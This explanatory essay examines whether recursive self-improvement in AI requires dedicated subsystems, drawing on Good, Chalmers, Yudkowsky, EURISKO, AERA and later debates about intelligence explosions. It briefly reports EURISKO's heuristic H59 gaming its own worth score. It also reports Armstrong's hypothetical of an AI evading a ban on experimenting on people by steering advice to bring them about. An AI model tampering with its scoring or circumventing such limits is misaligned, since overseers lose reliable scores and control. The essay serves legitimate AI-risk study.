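# Does recursive self-improvement require an AI to contain dedicated subsystems for learning and improving itself?

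## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would count as a dedicated subsystem for it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or its successors, and the gains raise its ability to make further improvements. For example, an upgrade that makes an AI better at answering questions contributes to this process only if it also makes the AI better at producing the next upgrade. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s, and it has become a practical concern because AI companies now use their own models in the research that leads to later ones.

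Writers disagree about what an AI needs inside it for recursive self-improvement. Some think it needs a dedicated subsystem, meaning a distinct part whose specific job is learning or improving the AI. Others think that general skill at AI research is enough, or that the improvement can happen outside the AI altogether. *Recursive self improvement*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, says that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be able to improve itself. But it distinguishes "seed AIs", the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for AIs designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. It expects neural networks, which were not designed for that purpose, to have more difficulty improving themselves. This prediction matters because today's leading AI systems are neural networks.

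If self-improvement requires dedicated subsystems, either developers have to build them deliberately or training has to produce them by accident, and leaving them out might be a safeguard. If it doesn't, anyone who makes an AI better at engineering and research may be moving towards self-improvement without having chosen to. The stakes are high either way. The AI company Anthropic warned in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors could raise the risk of humans losing control.

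### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has three steps:

1. Suppose people build a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Good called this machine "ultraintelligent".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
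3. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and the result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this proviso in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but many others omit it.

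Good guessed that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but his argument for the explosion depends only on what the machine can do. The machine doesn't have to alter itself either, because it designs other machines.

The weak point is the repetition in step 3, which assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, calls this assumption the "proportionality thesis". The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not always better designers, or if returns diminish. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10% gain that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and a 2.5% gain in the one after. A system that starts at 100 and follows this pattern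 forever never reaches 122.

Chalmers also pointed out that the loop could start with a system far less intelligent than a person, provided it could produce something significantly better than itself, which could then do the same. He didn't think it obvious that any such system exists. Good's machine is good at design by definition, since it is good at everything, but a weaker machine would need some other source of design ability. This is where a dedicated subsystem has its most natural role.

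### Models, training and agents

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. The numbers that determine those calculations are the network's weights, and a large model has billions of them. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly giving the network examples or tasks, measuring how far its outputs fall short, and adjusting the weights to reduce the shortfall. The training process includes this program, the data, and the people who choose the data, and it is normally outside the model. When training ends, the developers copy the weights, but not the training program, to the computers that will serve users.

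A frozen model is one whose weights do not change while people use it. Ordinary chatbots are usually frozen. A frozen model can still respond to what a user has just told it.

Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model, and gives memory, a computer interface and web browsers as examples. The harness gives the model a description of the situation, carries out the action the model requests, returns the result, and repeats until the task is done.

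An improvement can change the model's weights, which takes some kind of training, or the harness, which may take no more than editing a text file. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improvement methods, divides the field the same way. An agent built on a frozen model can still improve if something rewrites its prompts, adds to its memory or gives it a better tool.

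### Four jobs in every round

An agent that fixes software bugs can be improved in rounds. For example, someone or something might suggest a new line in the agent's prompt that tells it to run the tests before submitting a fix. The line is added to the prompt file, and the old and new versions each attempt the same 100 bugs. If the new version fixes more of them, it replaces the old one and the next round starts from there.

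Each round of improvement therefore involves proposing a change, applying it, judging it and keeping it. The improver is whatever proposes and applies changes. The judge is whatever determines whether a change was an improvement, which may be a test, a proof, a model, a person or the world. The task agent is the program that does the ordinary work (here, fixing bugs).

Zhou, Yu and colleagues write one round in almost the same terms:

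$$A_{t+1} = R(A_t, F(P(A_t)))$$

Here $A_t$ is the whole agent at round $t$, including both model and harness. $P$ generates a change and applies it, so its output is a complete modified agent. $F$ collects feedback on that modified agent, and $R$ determines what carries over to the next round.

Keeping improvements is the easiest job to overlook. An agent that finds a clever method during one task but has lost it by the next has not improved in the relevant sense. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-improvement in robotics, makes this a formal condition. A change counts only if it outlasts the episode in which it arose, so that later generations start from it.

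All four jobs have to happen somewhere, but a self-improving AI doesn't need a dedicated part for each. The bug-fixing agent might write the new line, edit its own prompt, run the comparison and save the result, all with the same model it uses for fixing bugs. Or a programmer might do all of this by hand. The methods in the survey by Zhou, Yu and colleagues differ in who produces the changes. In some it is the agent being improved, in others it is a separate "teacher", and in others they share the work.

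There may still be good reasons to give one of the jobs to a separate part, but the fact that the job exists isn't enough to justify doing so.

### What "contains a subsystem" could mean

Whether a self-improving AI must contain a dedicated subsystem also depends on what "contains" means, and writers use the word in at least three ways.

On the most literal reading, the subsystem is a part that designers built. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that intelligence in general has many interdependent parts that specialise in internal functions. He compared them to the heart, which doesn't help a person run down prey in the way that legs do, but without which the whole body stops working. If self-improvement depends on a part like this, an AI without that part could not improve itself, and an engineer could check for the part by reading the design.

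A subsystem might also be a specialised structure that arose in training without anyone planning it. Researchers would have to look for it among the weights, and even if they found one, they might have trouble working out what it was for. The human brain provides a similar case, which Yudkowsky used for a different purpose. Neuroscientists have identified a region that seems to specialise in recognising faces, but evidence from brain damage suggests that it also serves other kinds of fine visual expertise. Likewise, a structure inside a neural network that looked like a self-improvement module might turn out to be general machinery for, say, finding errors in code, which would make it important to self-improvement but not dedicated to it.

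The loosest reading of "dedicated subsystem" counts processes outside the AI. The usual training process is a clear example of a dedicated improver, since its whole job is to change the model, but the model does not contain it. Whether "the AI" contains it depends on where one draws the boundary. Zhou, Yang and colleagues use a wide boundary. Their framework counts a training server, or a separate agent that edits code, as part of the robot's system whenever the system's improvement procedure calls on it and it writes changes into what the next generation inherits. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim that self-improvement requires a dedicated subsystem nearly trivial, because if whatever does the improving counts as part of the AI, every self-improving AI contains an improver. The claim is substantive only with a narrower boundary, around the model and its harness.

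The word "self" is similarly ambiguous. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" kind, in which AI researchers replace human ones and train a better AI, from a "hard" kind, in which an AI changes its own architecture while keeping its memories and goals. The poster suspected that the hard kind might be impossible for neural networks. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts both an AI that reworks its own files and an AI that builds a new system as recursive self-improvement, and he includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work. This broad usage fits Good's argument better, since Good's machine builds successors. It also makes a dedicated internal part look less necessary, because an AI that trains a successor can use the same outside tools that human researchers use.

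### Learning, and improving how one learns

A chess program learns when it plays a million games against itself and adjusts its weights after each one. If the rule for adjusting the weights stays the same throughout, the program gets better at chess but no better at learning chess. Improving how it learns would require changing that rule, the choice of practice games, or the way the program judges its own play.

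Zhou, Yang and colleagues call changes to what a system can do "capability-level" and changes to its improvement procedure "meta-level". By their account, most existing work changes only capabilities. Continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring skills without losing earlier ones, is an example, since the designer normally fixes the update rule in advance. To test whether a system has become better at improving, they propose having the old and revised improvement procedures each produce a successor from the same generation of the system, with the same experience and budget. The system passes if the revised procedure's successor scores higher across a range of tasks. They found no robot in the literature that meets their full definition. For AI in general, Wu, Xu and colleagues conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that systems have, in limited settings, improved how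 they produce later updates, but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

When an AI is learning to do AI research, getting better at the task and getting better at improving AI can be the same thing.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky drew a related distinction in 2002 between weak and strong self-improvement. He divided self-improvement into an improver and a "content base", the material the improver works on. In weak self-improvement, an external improver of roughly constant intelligence acts on a growing content base. His examples were evolution acting on the genes of early humans, and human brains acting on culture. In strong self-improvement, gains in the content base make the improver itself more intelligent.

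Feedback can speed up improvement. Suppose a system starts with an ability of 100. If an improver that never changes adds 10 points each round, the system reaches 200 after ten rounds. If each round's gain is instead 10% of the current level, because a better system makes proportionately bigger improvements, it reaches about 259. The last column of the table adds Chalmers's case, in which the percentage gain halves every round.

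| Rounds | +10 points each round | +10% each round | +10%, then +5%, then +2.5%, ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 121 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 121 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 | 121 |

After one round the three are indistinguishable. Ord describes the general pattern with a standard growth equation, $\dot{A} = kA^r$, in which the speed of improvement depends on the current ability $A$ raised to some power $r$. When $r = 0$, ability doesn't affect the speed, so growth is linear, as in the +10 column. When $r = 1$, growth is exponential, as in the +10% column. When $r$ is above 1, ability would become infinite at a finite date, which Ord takes as a sign that the model must break down before then. The table shows growth by round, not by month, and Ord stresses that the length of a round also matters a great deal.

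Weak self-improvement can be faster than linear, because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire even if brains stay the same. Yudkowsky described the growth of human culture as exponential, though he later preferred "accelerating". Strong self-improvement, meanwhile, may start slowly. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the work in the early stages, when the AI could improve only a few of its own components, and he said one could not count on even exponential growth at that point.

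The sums don't include the improver's location. Yudkowsky defines weak self-improvement as having an improver that is both external and constant, but an improver can have one property without the other. A training program outside the model gets stronger every round if each new model writes a better version of it. An improver inside the AI can also stay constant. Yudkowsky's example of the lowest stage of self-improvement is an AI with a limited set of rigid routines, which it applies everywhere until it runs out of things to fix. Such an AI has a dedicated subsystem for improving itself but gains very little from it.

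Yudkowsky came close to saying this in a mailing-list exchange with the researcher Eric Baum. Baum had suggested that the top level of an intelligent system may be a simple, fixed piece of code, like an auctioneer who knows only how to pick the highest bid. Improving the levels beneath it, he argued, could work just as well as improving the top. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, replied that this had little bearing on Good's idea, because an agent can use all of its intelligence to improve itself, whichever level matters most. He thought the depth of the possible changes was more important. People can pass on better habits of thought, but they cannot use thought to speed up their neurons from 200 cycles a second to 200 million.

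## Why did early designs for self-improving AI include special parts?

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had to write by hand the parts that let a program improve itself, because they couldn't start with a model that could already program, as developers can now. The best-known attempt at such a program was EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived in 1976. In his 2008 blog post *Recursion Magic*, Yudkowsky suggested that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built.

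### EURISKO and the rules that edit rules

Lenat designed EURISKO to fix a problem with his previous program, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what is worth trying. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1980) gives the example of a heuristic that suggests taking an operation with two inputs of the same type and giving it the same input twice. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. AM got from sets to arithmetic and prime numbers by steps like these.

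Lenat's program AM found few good concepts after its first 200 or so discoveries. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, a journalist's account of Lenat's work, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, with AM defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, blamed AM's inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had reached. Its heuristics suited sets, but by then it was working on number theory. In Yudkowsky's later terms, AM was capable only of weak self-improvement, because its stock of concepts grew while its method of improving them stayed fixed.

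Lenat's solution was to treat heuristics as another subject for the program to explore. EURISKO stored each heuristic in the same kind of record as any other concept, with labelled slots for properties such as its conditions, actions and estimated worth. The program could therefore use heuristics to examine and change other heuristics.

*EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 report on the program, describes one such change. A heuristic recommended generalising any operator that had often succeeded, and a heuristic called H12 fitted that description. EURISKO made a looser version of H12 by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new version applied to more situations in principle but was no more useful in practice, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. After tracking how these rules performed, it permanently adopted one that forbade replacing AND with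 OR in a heuristic's conditions. This slightly improved how the program improves itself.

In 1980 Lenat concluded that a program like EURISKO does not need a separate body of higher-level rules for working on its ordinary ones. A rule such as "find the component that uses the most resources and replace it with more specialised alternatives" works on a laboratory procedure, a mathematical function or another heuristic, and the same code can run it in each case. By 1983 EURISKO had nevertheless created a category for rules that can operate on other rules, and it kept the category because those rules took much longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat called this unfortunate for his philosophy. But every rule in the category still worked on both rules and ordinary concepts, so the category was closer to a label than to a separate part. EURISKO contained plenty of hand-written material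 for self-improvement, but it had no separate subsystem for improving itself.

Lenat did have to design the format of the heuristics specially. At first each heuristic had two main slots, IF and THEN, and many of them held more than a page of code. Almost every edit ruined the heuristic. Over about six years Lenat split these slots into many narrower ones, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to 3 and a high percentage of edits produced useful heuristics. In *Discovery Systems*, a paper on Lenat's programs and a successor, Haase (1987) says one lesson of EURISKO is that the form in which a discovery program writes down its knowledge has to correspond closely to what the knowledge means.

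### What EURISKO achieved

EURISKO's most public success was at Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game, and EURISKO simulated battles between fleets, compared the winners with the losers and turned the differences into new design heuristics. Most human entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 national tournament in the United States. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of EURISKO's designs useless. Its more general heuristics still worked, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs, and EURISKO won again.

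After every 12 hours or so of running time, Lenat went through EURISKO's results himself, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding the ones he liked. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. He reported that EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics in set theory or number theory. He thought this might be because mathematicians had already explored these fields thoroughly, or because he had organised EURISKO's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

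Lenat stored EURISKO's control loop, the code that selects the next task, in a form that the program could edit, so that EURISKO could improve it. He reported that the edits always caused bugs, which he attributed partly to EURISKO's inadequate mastery of programming. A better self-editing module would not obviously have helped, because EURISKO could already edit some of its most important code but couldn't program well enough to improve it.

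Another problem came from a heuristic called H59, which quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat couldn't see what it was doing that was so valuable. When he monitored it, he found that whenever the program recorded a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Any safeguard in the ordinary code would have been open to the same kind of tampering, since the heuristics could edit that code too. Lenat eventually added a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. This was a separate part, and EURISKO seems to have needed it, but its job was to keep the scoring honest, not to propose improvements. (A different heuristic recommended deleting every heuristic that the program had created. It was one of the first to go.)

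Most of this evidence comes from Lenat, who kept EURISKO's source code to himself. Other people witnessed the tournament wins, but for four decades outsiders had little way to check how far the program was responsible for the other reported results. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by the pseudonymous programmer White_Flame, describes how the code was found in public archives in late 2023.

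Lenat's next big project was Cyc, a huge hand-built store of general knowledge. According to a LessWrong wiki entry, he started it to supply EURISKO with that knowledge. If so, Lenat, who knew EURISKO best, thought it needed general knowledge more than better machinery for editing rules.

### Yudkowsky's argument for many parts

In his 2002 paper, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky complained that later AI programs had hardly reused EURISKO's self-modifying heuristics. He said researchers had treated EURISKO as a failed theory of intelligence when they could have treated it as a useful tool. He blamed "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. Physicists win Nobel Prizes by finding simple laws underneath complicated phenomena. But everyone already knows that an AI consists of ones and zeros at the lowest level, and knowing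 this hardly helps anyone design one.

His own theory has five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The higher levels depend on the lower ones, and many of the parts do internal jobs, like the heart in the earlier analogy. Because the parts depend on each other, a designer can't expect each one to add a little intelligence on its own.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with an eye that needs a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. If 20% of a population has the gene for each part, and the genes are independent, the chance that an individual has all five is

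$$0.2^5 = \frac{1}{3125}$$

Evolution can hardly select for a complete eye under those conditions. It has to build complex organs gradually, out of pieces already useful for something else, whereas a human designer can add all five parts at once. Yudkowsky therefore expected a successful AI project to begin with a crude version of every necessary part, working together as "a complete but imbecilic mind", and to use whatever intelligence resulted to help build the next version.

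The idea behind seed AI is to give an AI subsystems that it can inspect and change. People have very little access to the machinery underneath their deliberate thought, because human brains acquired most of their structure before anyone could think about brains. For example, people cannot watch themselves form a memory or choose to store it differently. Yudkowsky describes a loop in which a seed AI's subsystems produce talents, talents and experience produce skills such as programming, and skill at programming can "wrap around" to improve the subsystems.

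Yudkowsky's paper describes recursive self-improvement as a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". A program without significant intelligence to begin with would stay at the level of an optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster without changing their design. The LessWrong wiki's entry on seed AI instead describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and reaches human level or beyond by repeatedly rewriting its own source code.

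So the paper defends special parts mainly as a way to produce general intelligence, which then makes self-improvement possible. When Yudkowsky argues that seed AI is possible, he barely mentions special parts. He says that if people can build an AI with roughly human intelligence, it would be "biological chauvinism" to insist that this AI could never learn to improve its own code, since people would already have solved that problem. This is very close to Good's argument, and someone who thinks general skill is enough for self-improvement could accept it as it stands.

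Later progress in neural networks has weakened the claim that designers must supply the parts. Yudkowsky accepted that, with enough computing power, people could train neural networks on a wide range of problems, but he called such networks "generically" rather than generally intelligent. Since then, developers have got very broad abilities out of neural networks by using far more computing power and data, without first designing separate machinery for concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Yudkowsky could still be right that intelligence has many parts, because the networks may well contain specialised parts that arose in training.

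### A sense for code

Yudkowsky did propose one special part specifically for programming, a "codic cortex". In a mailing-list post, *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) explains it by exact analogy with the visual cortex, the brain region that turns raw signals from the eyes into edges, shapes and objects. A codic cortex would do the same for computer programs, starting from low-level features and building up to high-level ones.

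A human programmer reading a program that plays noughts and crosses works out what each line does, then infers the purpose of the whole program. Unless the program is very short, the programmer soon loses track of the details and has to reason from memory about what the code is supposed to do. An AI with a codic cortex would take in all of the code at once, up to the limits of its working memory, and would notice a missing safety check as directly as a person sees the edge of a knife. Yudkowsky suggested that one way to do this was to run each line on perhaps a hundred carefully chosen inputs and a thousand random ones, and build up a statistical picture of its behaviour.

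The codic cortex is a dedicated subsystem for perceiving code, which would be useful for self-improvement and for any other programming. It could not improve an AI by itself. "A codic cortex doesn't write code. It sees code," Yudkowsky wrote, and he added that a sense can do nothing without a larger system around it. That system would have to form concepts about the code, think of a change and judge whether the change was good.

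Yudkowsky wanted an AI to have a sense for code because he thought humans were bad at programming. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the Codic Cortex*, he compares a human programmer to a blind painter who doesn't even have a visual cortex and has to draw one pixel at a time. He inferred in his 2002 paper that an AI with this sense might outdo human programmers even if its general intelligence was fairly primitive. If he was right, this would explain how a system much less intelligent than a person could be good enough at design to start recursive self-improvement, which is the difficulty that Chalmers raised.

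The biological premise looks right. Anna Ivanova, then a neuroscientist at MIT, pointed out that programming is too recent for the brain to have any hardwired mechanism for it. A brain-imaging study, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, found that reading code draws on a network in the frontal and parietal lobes that people also use for logic. So human programmers rely on general reasoning abilities.

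A special sense for code might not help much. Garry Kasparov, an example from Yudkowsky's own post, reached the top of chess without a "chess cortex" by building powerful concepts on top of ordinary vision. Code may also be a poor subject for a sense. Vision works partly by throwing away detail, since one patch of wall is much like another, but a single wrong character can break a program. Some of the questions programmers most want to answer, such as whether a program will ever finish running, also have no method of solution that works for every program. An AI could still have a good eye for ordinary, tidy code, but it would need careful reasoning to find many of the bugs, as humans do.

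### AERA, an architecture built to grow

Yudkowsky's paper only describes a design, but in the early 2010s Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavík University and his colleagues built a system for a similar purpose, called AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture). Thórisson believed that hand-designing each mental function would never scale to general intelligence, so engineers should design the conditions for growth and let the system develop its own functions.

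AERA's knowledge consists of small models of cause and effect, which it runs forwards to make predictions and backwards to make plans. Its designers built in machinery that creates new models when a prediction fails or a goal is achieved unexpectedly, records how well each model predicts, and removes those that predict badly. A scheduler gives computing time to the most valuable jobs, because AERA has to act in real time. All of this is dedicated machinery in the literal sense, since engineers designed it for learning.

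In the main demonstration, an AERA agent watched people conduct TV-style interviews and learned to take part in one itself, using speech and gesture. It started with a few pages of code and wrote the equivalent of thousands of lines more. This was impressive for its time, and it shows that built-in machinery for growth can work. It is weaker evidence about recursion, which the team described as "bounded", because learning to conduct an interview doesn't show that the agent also became better at acquiring skills. Learning the next task faster or with less help would be better evidence of that.

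### What is left of the case now that models can program

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that Yudkowsky's picture of programming did not match the modern world well. AI systems were learning to write code with styles and tools similar to those of humans, and without any new sense. Christiano also thought software engineering would probably pass human level at broadly the same time as other abilities, and saw no reason to expect AI to become superhuman at improving AI while it was still mediocre at everything else. On this view self-improvement would start gradually, as AI took over more and more of the ordinary research and engineering.

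Christiano's first point has held up. The leading AI models are now very capable programmers, but they are general-purpose models with no codic cortex, and they read code as text, just as they read English. They can easily do things that Yudkowsky's 2002 paper described as beyond the AI of its day, such as recognising that two differently built data structures serve the same purpose.

Today's models do resemble Yudkowsky's proposal in one way. A model processes all the text it has been given in parallel, so unlike a human reader, it can take in a whole file at once. Training may also have produced internal features that respond to patterns in code at several levels. If so, the models have something like a sense for code, but it arose in training and is probably hard to separate from the machinery they use for everything else.

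Christiano's second point is harder to assess. Coding is now one of the things AI does best, but there are more ordinary explanations for this than a special part. Developers have enormous amounts of code to train on, and a computer can check automatically whether a program passes its tests.

The best surviving argument for deliberate design is that even a good programmer needs something understandable to work on. In the same 2022 discussion, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded), said that recursive self-improvement would be easier to start in a "clean" mind than in a huge opaque model. He also doubted that language models would get as far as fully automated programming. That doubt looks much weaker now, but he has a point about opaque models. EURISKO's heuristics became editable only after Lenat had broken them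 into short pieces with labelled purposes. A model that opened its own weights file would find billions of unlabelled numbers, and it could be an excellent programmer without knowing which ones to change.

This blocks the most direct version of Yudkowsky's loop, in which an AI uses its programming skill to improve the subsystems that produced that skill. A model can still improve itself indirectly, because the harness and the training program are ordinary code that it can rewrite. The training program can then make the changes to the weights that the model can't work out by inspection.

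## Is general skill at designing AI enough?

An AI that rewrites its own harness and training program is doing the same work as the engineers who wrote them. Those engineers have no special organ for improving AI, so perhaps the AI doesn't need a special part either. This argument applies Good's reasoning to a system's own design:

1. Designing AI is a skill like any other, made up of things like writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results.
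2. A generally able system has this skill.
3. The system's own design is one more object it can work on.
4. So the system can improve itself without a special part for the purpose.

Soares and Bensinger defend a similar view in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had talked so much about recursive self-improvement because it supported the broader conclusion that a sufficiently smart AI would rapidly leave humans far behind. This conclusion doesn't depend on anyone building a seed AI. They thought the first general reasoners could plausibly get a big boost if people set them to work on their own architecture. A commenter replied that the institute, under its earlier name, had intended to build a seed AI. That seems a fair historical correction, but it doesn't affect the argument.

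### An ordinary skill, unevenly spread

Human researchers are good evidence for the first premise. In a written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that people built nuclear plants with brains that evolution had selected for tasks like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). AI research, like programming, is too recent for the brain to have a part that evolved for it.

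The brain may still contain many specialised parts. A commenter in another online discussion compared general intelligence to a toolbox, which has no single tool for building wardrobes but might hold a saw, a drill and other tools that a person can use together to build one. A mind could similarly do AI research by using many specialised parts, without having a part dedicated to it.

The second premise is weaker, because "generally able" describes an average and AI abilities are uneven. Christiano guessed in 2022 that AI would become superhuman at between 15% and 60% of tasks before it became superhuman at AI research. He called the range made up and gave it only 50% confidence. But if it is roughly right, an AI could outperform people at many tasks without outperforming them at AI research. The reverse is also possible, since developers can train a model heavily on programming and research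 while neglecting other skills. The argument depends on skill at designing AI, and general ability is only one way to get it.

AI research also involves several kinds of work, and writing code is only one of them. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the coding agent Claude Code. But if coding takes up half the time on a project, an AI that writes all the code instantly can only double the project's speed, because someone still has to choose the experiments and work out what the results mean. Researchers who build self-improving coding agents have also found that an agent's own benchmark score doesn't reliably predict how good its descendants will be.

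If a model is good at code but bad at choosing experiments, the obvious remedy is to train it on choosing experiments, as developers trained it on code. Gaps like this don't suggest that the model is missing a dedicated subsystem.

### A few deep ideas or many small ones

How much an AI skilled at designing AI could improve itself depends on where ability comes from. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on a blog they shared, and the debate has continued since. Yudkowsky thought a few deep features of a mind's architecture account for much of what it can do. Hanson thought ability comes mostly from a large stock of tools and knowledge, which many people and organisations build up separately.

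Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed, for example, about why humans are so much more capable than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky credited an improvement in brain architecture. Hanson thought the change mattered because it let people accumulate culture, and that this gain could happen only once.

If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that finds one good change to its architecture could get better at everything at once, including the search for the next change. LessWrong's wiki gives some of his other reasons for expecting sudden jumps. One improvement often makes another possible, there may be spare hardware that better software could use, and a search sometimes runs into a series of very easy problems.

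If Hanson is right, the AI won't find a change like that. It can make small improvements to its tools and learn individual facts, but most of what it needs will come from the rest of the economy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes a scenario of this kind and attributes the rough view behind it to Hanson, while noting that Hanson hadn't confirmed the description. In that scenario, no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, so AIs and the wider economy speed up together. Growth could still be very fast by today's standards, since Hanson has predicted that the world economy would double every month to every year.

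In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as support for his view. This program, from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used none of what people had worked out about the game over centuries, yet it surpassed them within days, with a simpler design than its predecessor. This is good evidence that a large stock of human knowledge isn't always necessary. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can get unlimited practice without learning anything from the outside world. AlphaGo Zero also didn't improve itself recursively, since its learning program stayed the same throughout.

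Language models get their wide range of skills from one fairly simple architecture, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. But they learned those skills from an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's view.

Neither view gives a reason to expect a dedicated subsystem for self-improvement. Yudkowsky thinks the most important machinery serves every skill. Hanson thinks an AI working alone would improve slowly however good its improvement module was, because most of the useful discoveries would happen elsewhere.

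### What a skilled system still needs

The third premise, that an AI's own design is one more object to work on, is true only if the AI can access that design. In a follow-up to the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky imagined the mathematician John von Neumann thinking very fast, with access to his own source code and copies of himself on which to test changes. He thought this von Neumann could very likely improve himself to superintelligence. The real von Neumann was just as talented but could not do this, because people cannot edit their own brains. The imagined version has added speed, access and copies, but no extra module for self-improvement.

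Most AIs don't have that access by default. A chatbot normally can't read its own weights file or edit the program that will train its successor. A developer can grant both permissions without changing the model.

An AI also needs computing power to find out which of its ideas work. A commenter on LessWrong estimated in 2023 that a serious test of a new design for general AI would cost at least $2 million, and that finding a decent design might take several thousand tests. At that price, 3,000 tests would cost at least $6 billion. Better judgement could reduce the number of tests, so skill can replace some of the computing power, but not all of it.

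Lastly, the AI needs a way to tell whether a change helped and somewhere to save it. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes agents that edit their own code, test the variants and keep the ones that score better. Their progress usually slows or stalls once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure. Even an agent that is an excellent programmer could get stuck this way.

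So skill alone is not enough. But human AI researchers also need code they can edit, computers, tests and a place to save their work. A company can supply or withhold these things, and nobody would describe them as parts of a researcher's mind.

### Improving without editing oneself

An AI's access to its own core may matter less than it seems. Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, pointed out in a short forum post that an AI can improve itself without modifying itself. The simplest way is to build another agent and transfer its resources and abilities to that agent. An AI could also change its surroundings. For instance, if its designers have forbidden it to experiment on people, it might give advice that leads to more natural experiments, and learn from those.

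In the comments, Armstrong compared this to getting to work faster. A person can train to run faster, which changes the person, or work from home, which gets the same result without training.

One reader objected that an AI with no knowledge of its own code, or of the principles behind it, could not build a strong sub-agent. The reader suggested letting an AI work in the outside world but locking its source code in a black box, provided no similar code existed elsewhere. That condition is hard to meet today. Researchers have published a great deal about how to build and train neural networks, and models learn from those publications, so a model can know how models work without seeing its own files.

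Partial changes are another option. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, a paper by Alexey Turchin, identifies around 30 sublevels at which an AI might improve, from its hardware to its learning to its master algorithm. Turchin expects diminishing returns at each level but thinks that gains at different levels could multiply. If an AI gained just 10% at each of 30 levels, the total would be

$$1.1^{30} \approx 17.4$$

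An AI that didn't change its master algorithm could still get most of that improvement. The calculation is optimistic because gains at different levels may overlap. For example, the same slow database can limit the benefit of both a faster chip and a more efficient program.

Not every gain of this sort is recursive. A tool that speeds up every later experiment will help an AI find its next improvement, but a calculator will help only if arithmetic was slowing its research.

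### Code and knowledge mixed together in the weights

In April 2023, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong questioned whether recursive self-improvement was still relevant now that the leading AIs are neural networks. The writer thought Yudkowsky's picture of a seed AI fixing flaws in its own source code doesn't suit neural networks, because training doesn't produce neat modules that an AI could inspect and replace.

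A commenter explained the difficulty more precisely by comparing a neural network with a conventional chess program. In the chess program, the code that searches for good moves is separate from the list of standard openings, so a programmer can speed up the search without thinking about the openings. In a neural network, the weights store both methods and facts, and the same weights may contribute to many of them. An edit meant to improve the network's reasoning could therefore damage the facts it stores about chemistry. Checking that nothing important had changed might be about as complicated as the network itself.

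Someone else suggested that AIs could learn to predict the effects of editing weights, as they have learned to predict how proteins fold. The post's author was sceptical. Training already runs the network on examples and measures its errors to find which way to adjust each weight, and any other method would have to do the same or some equivalent calculation.

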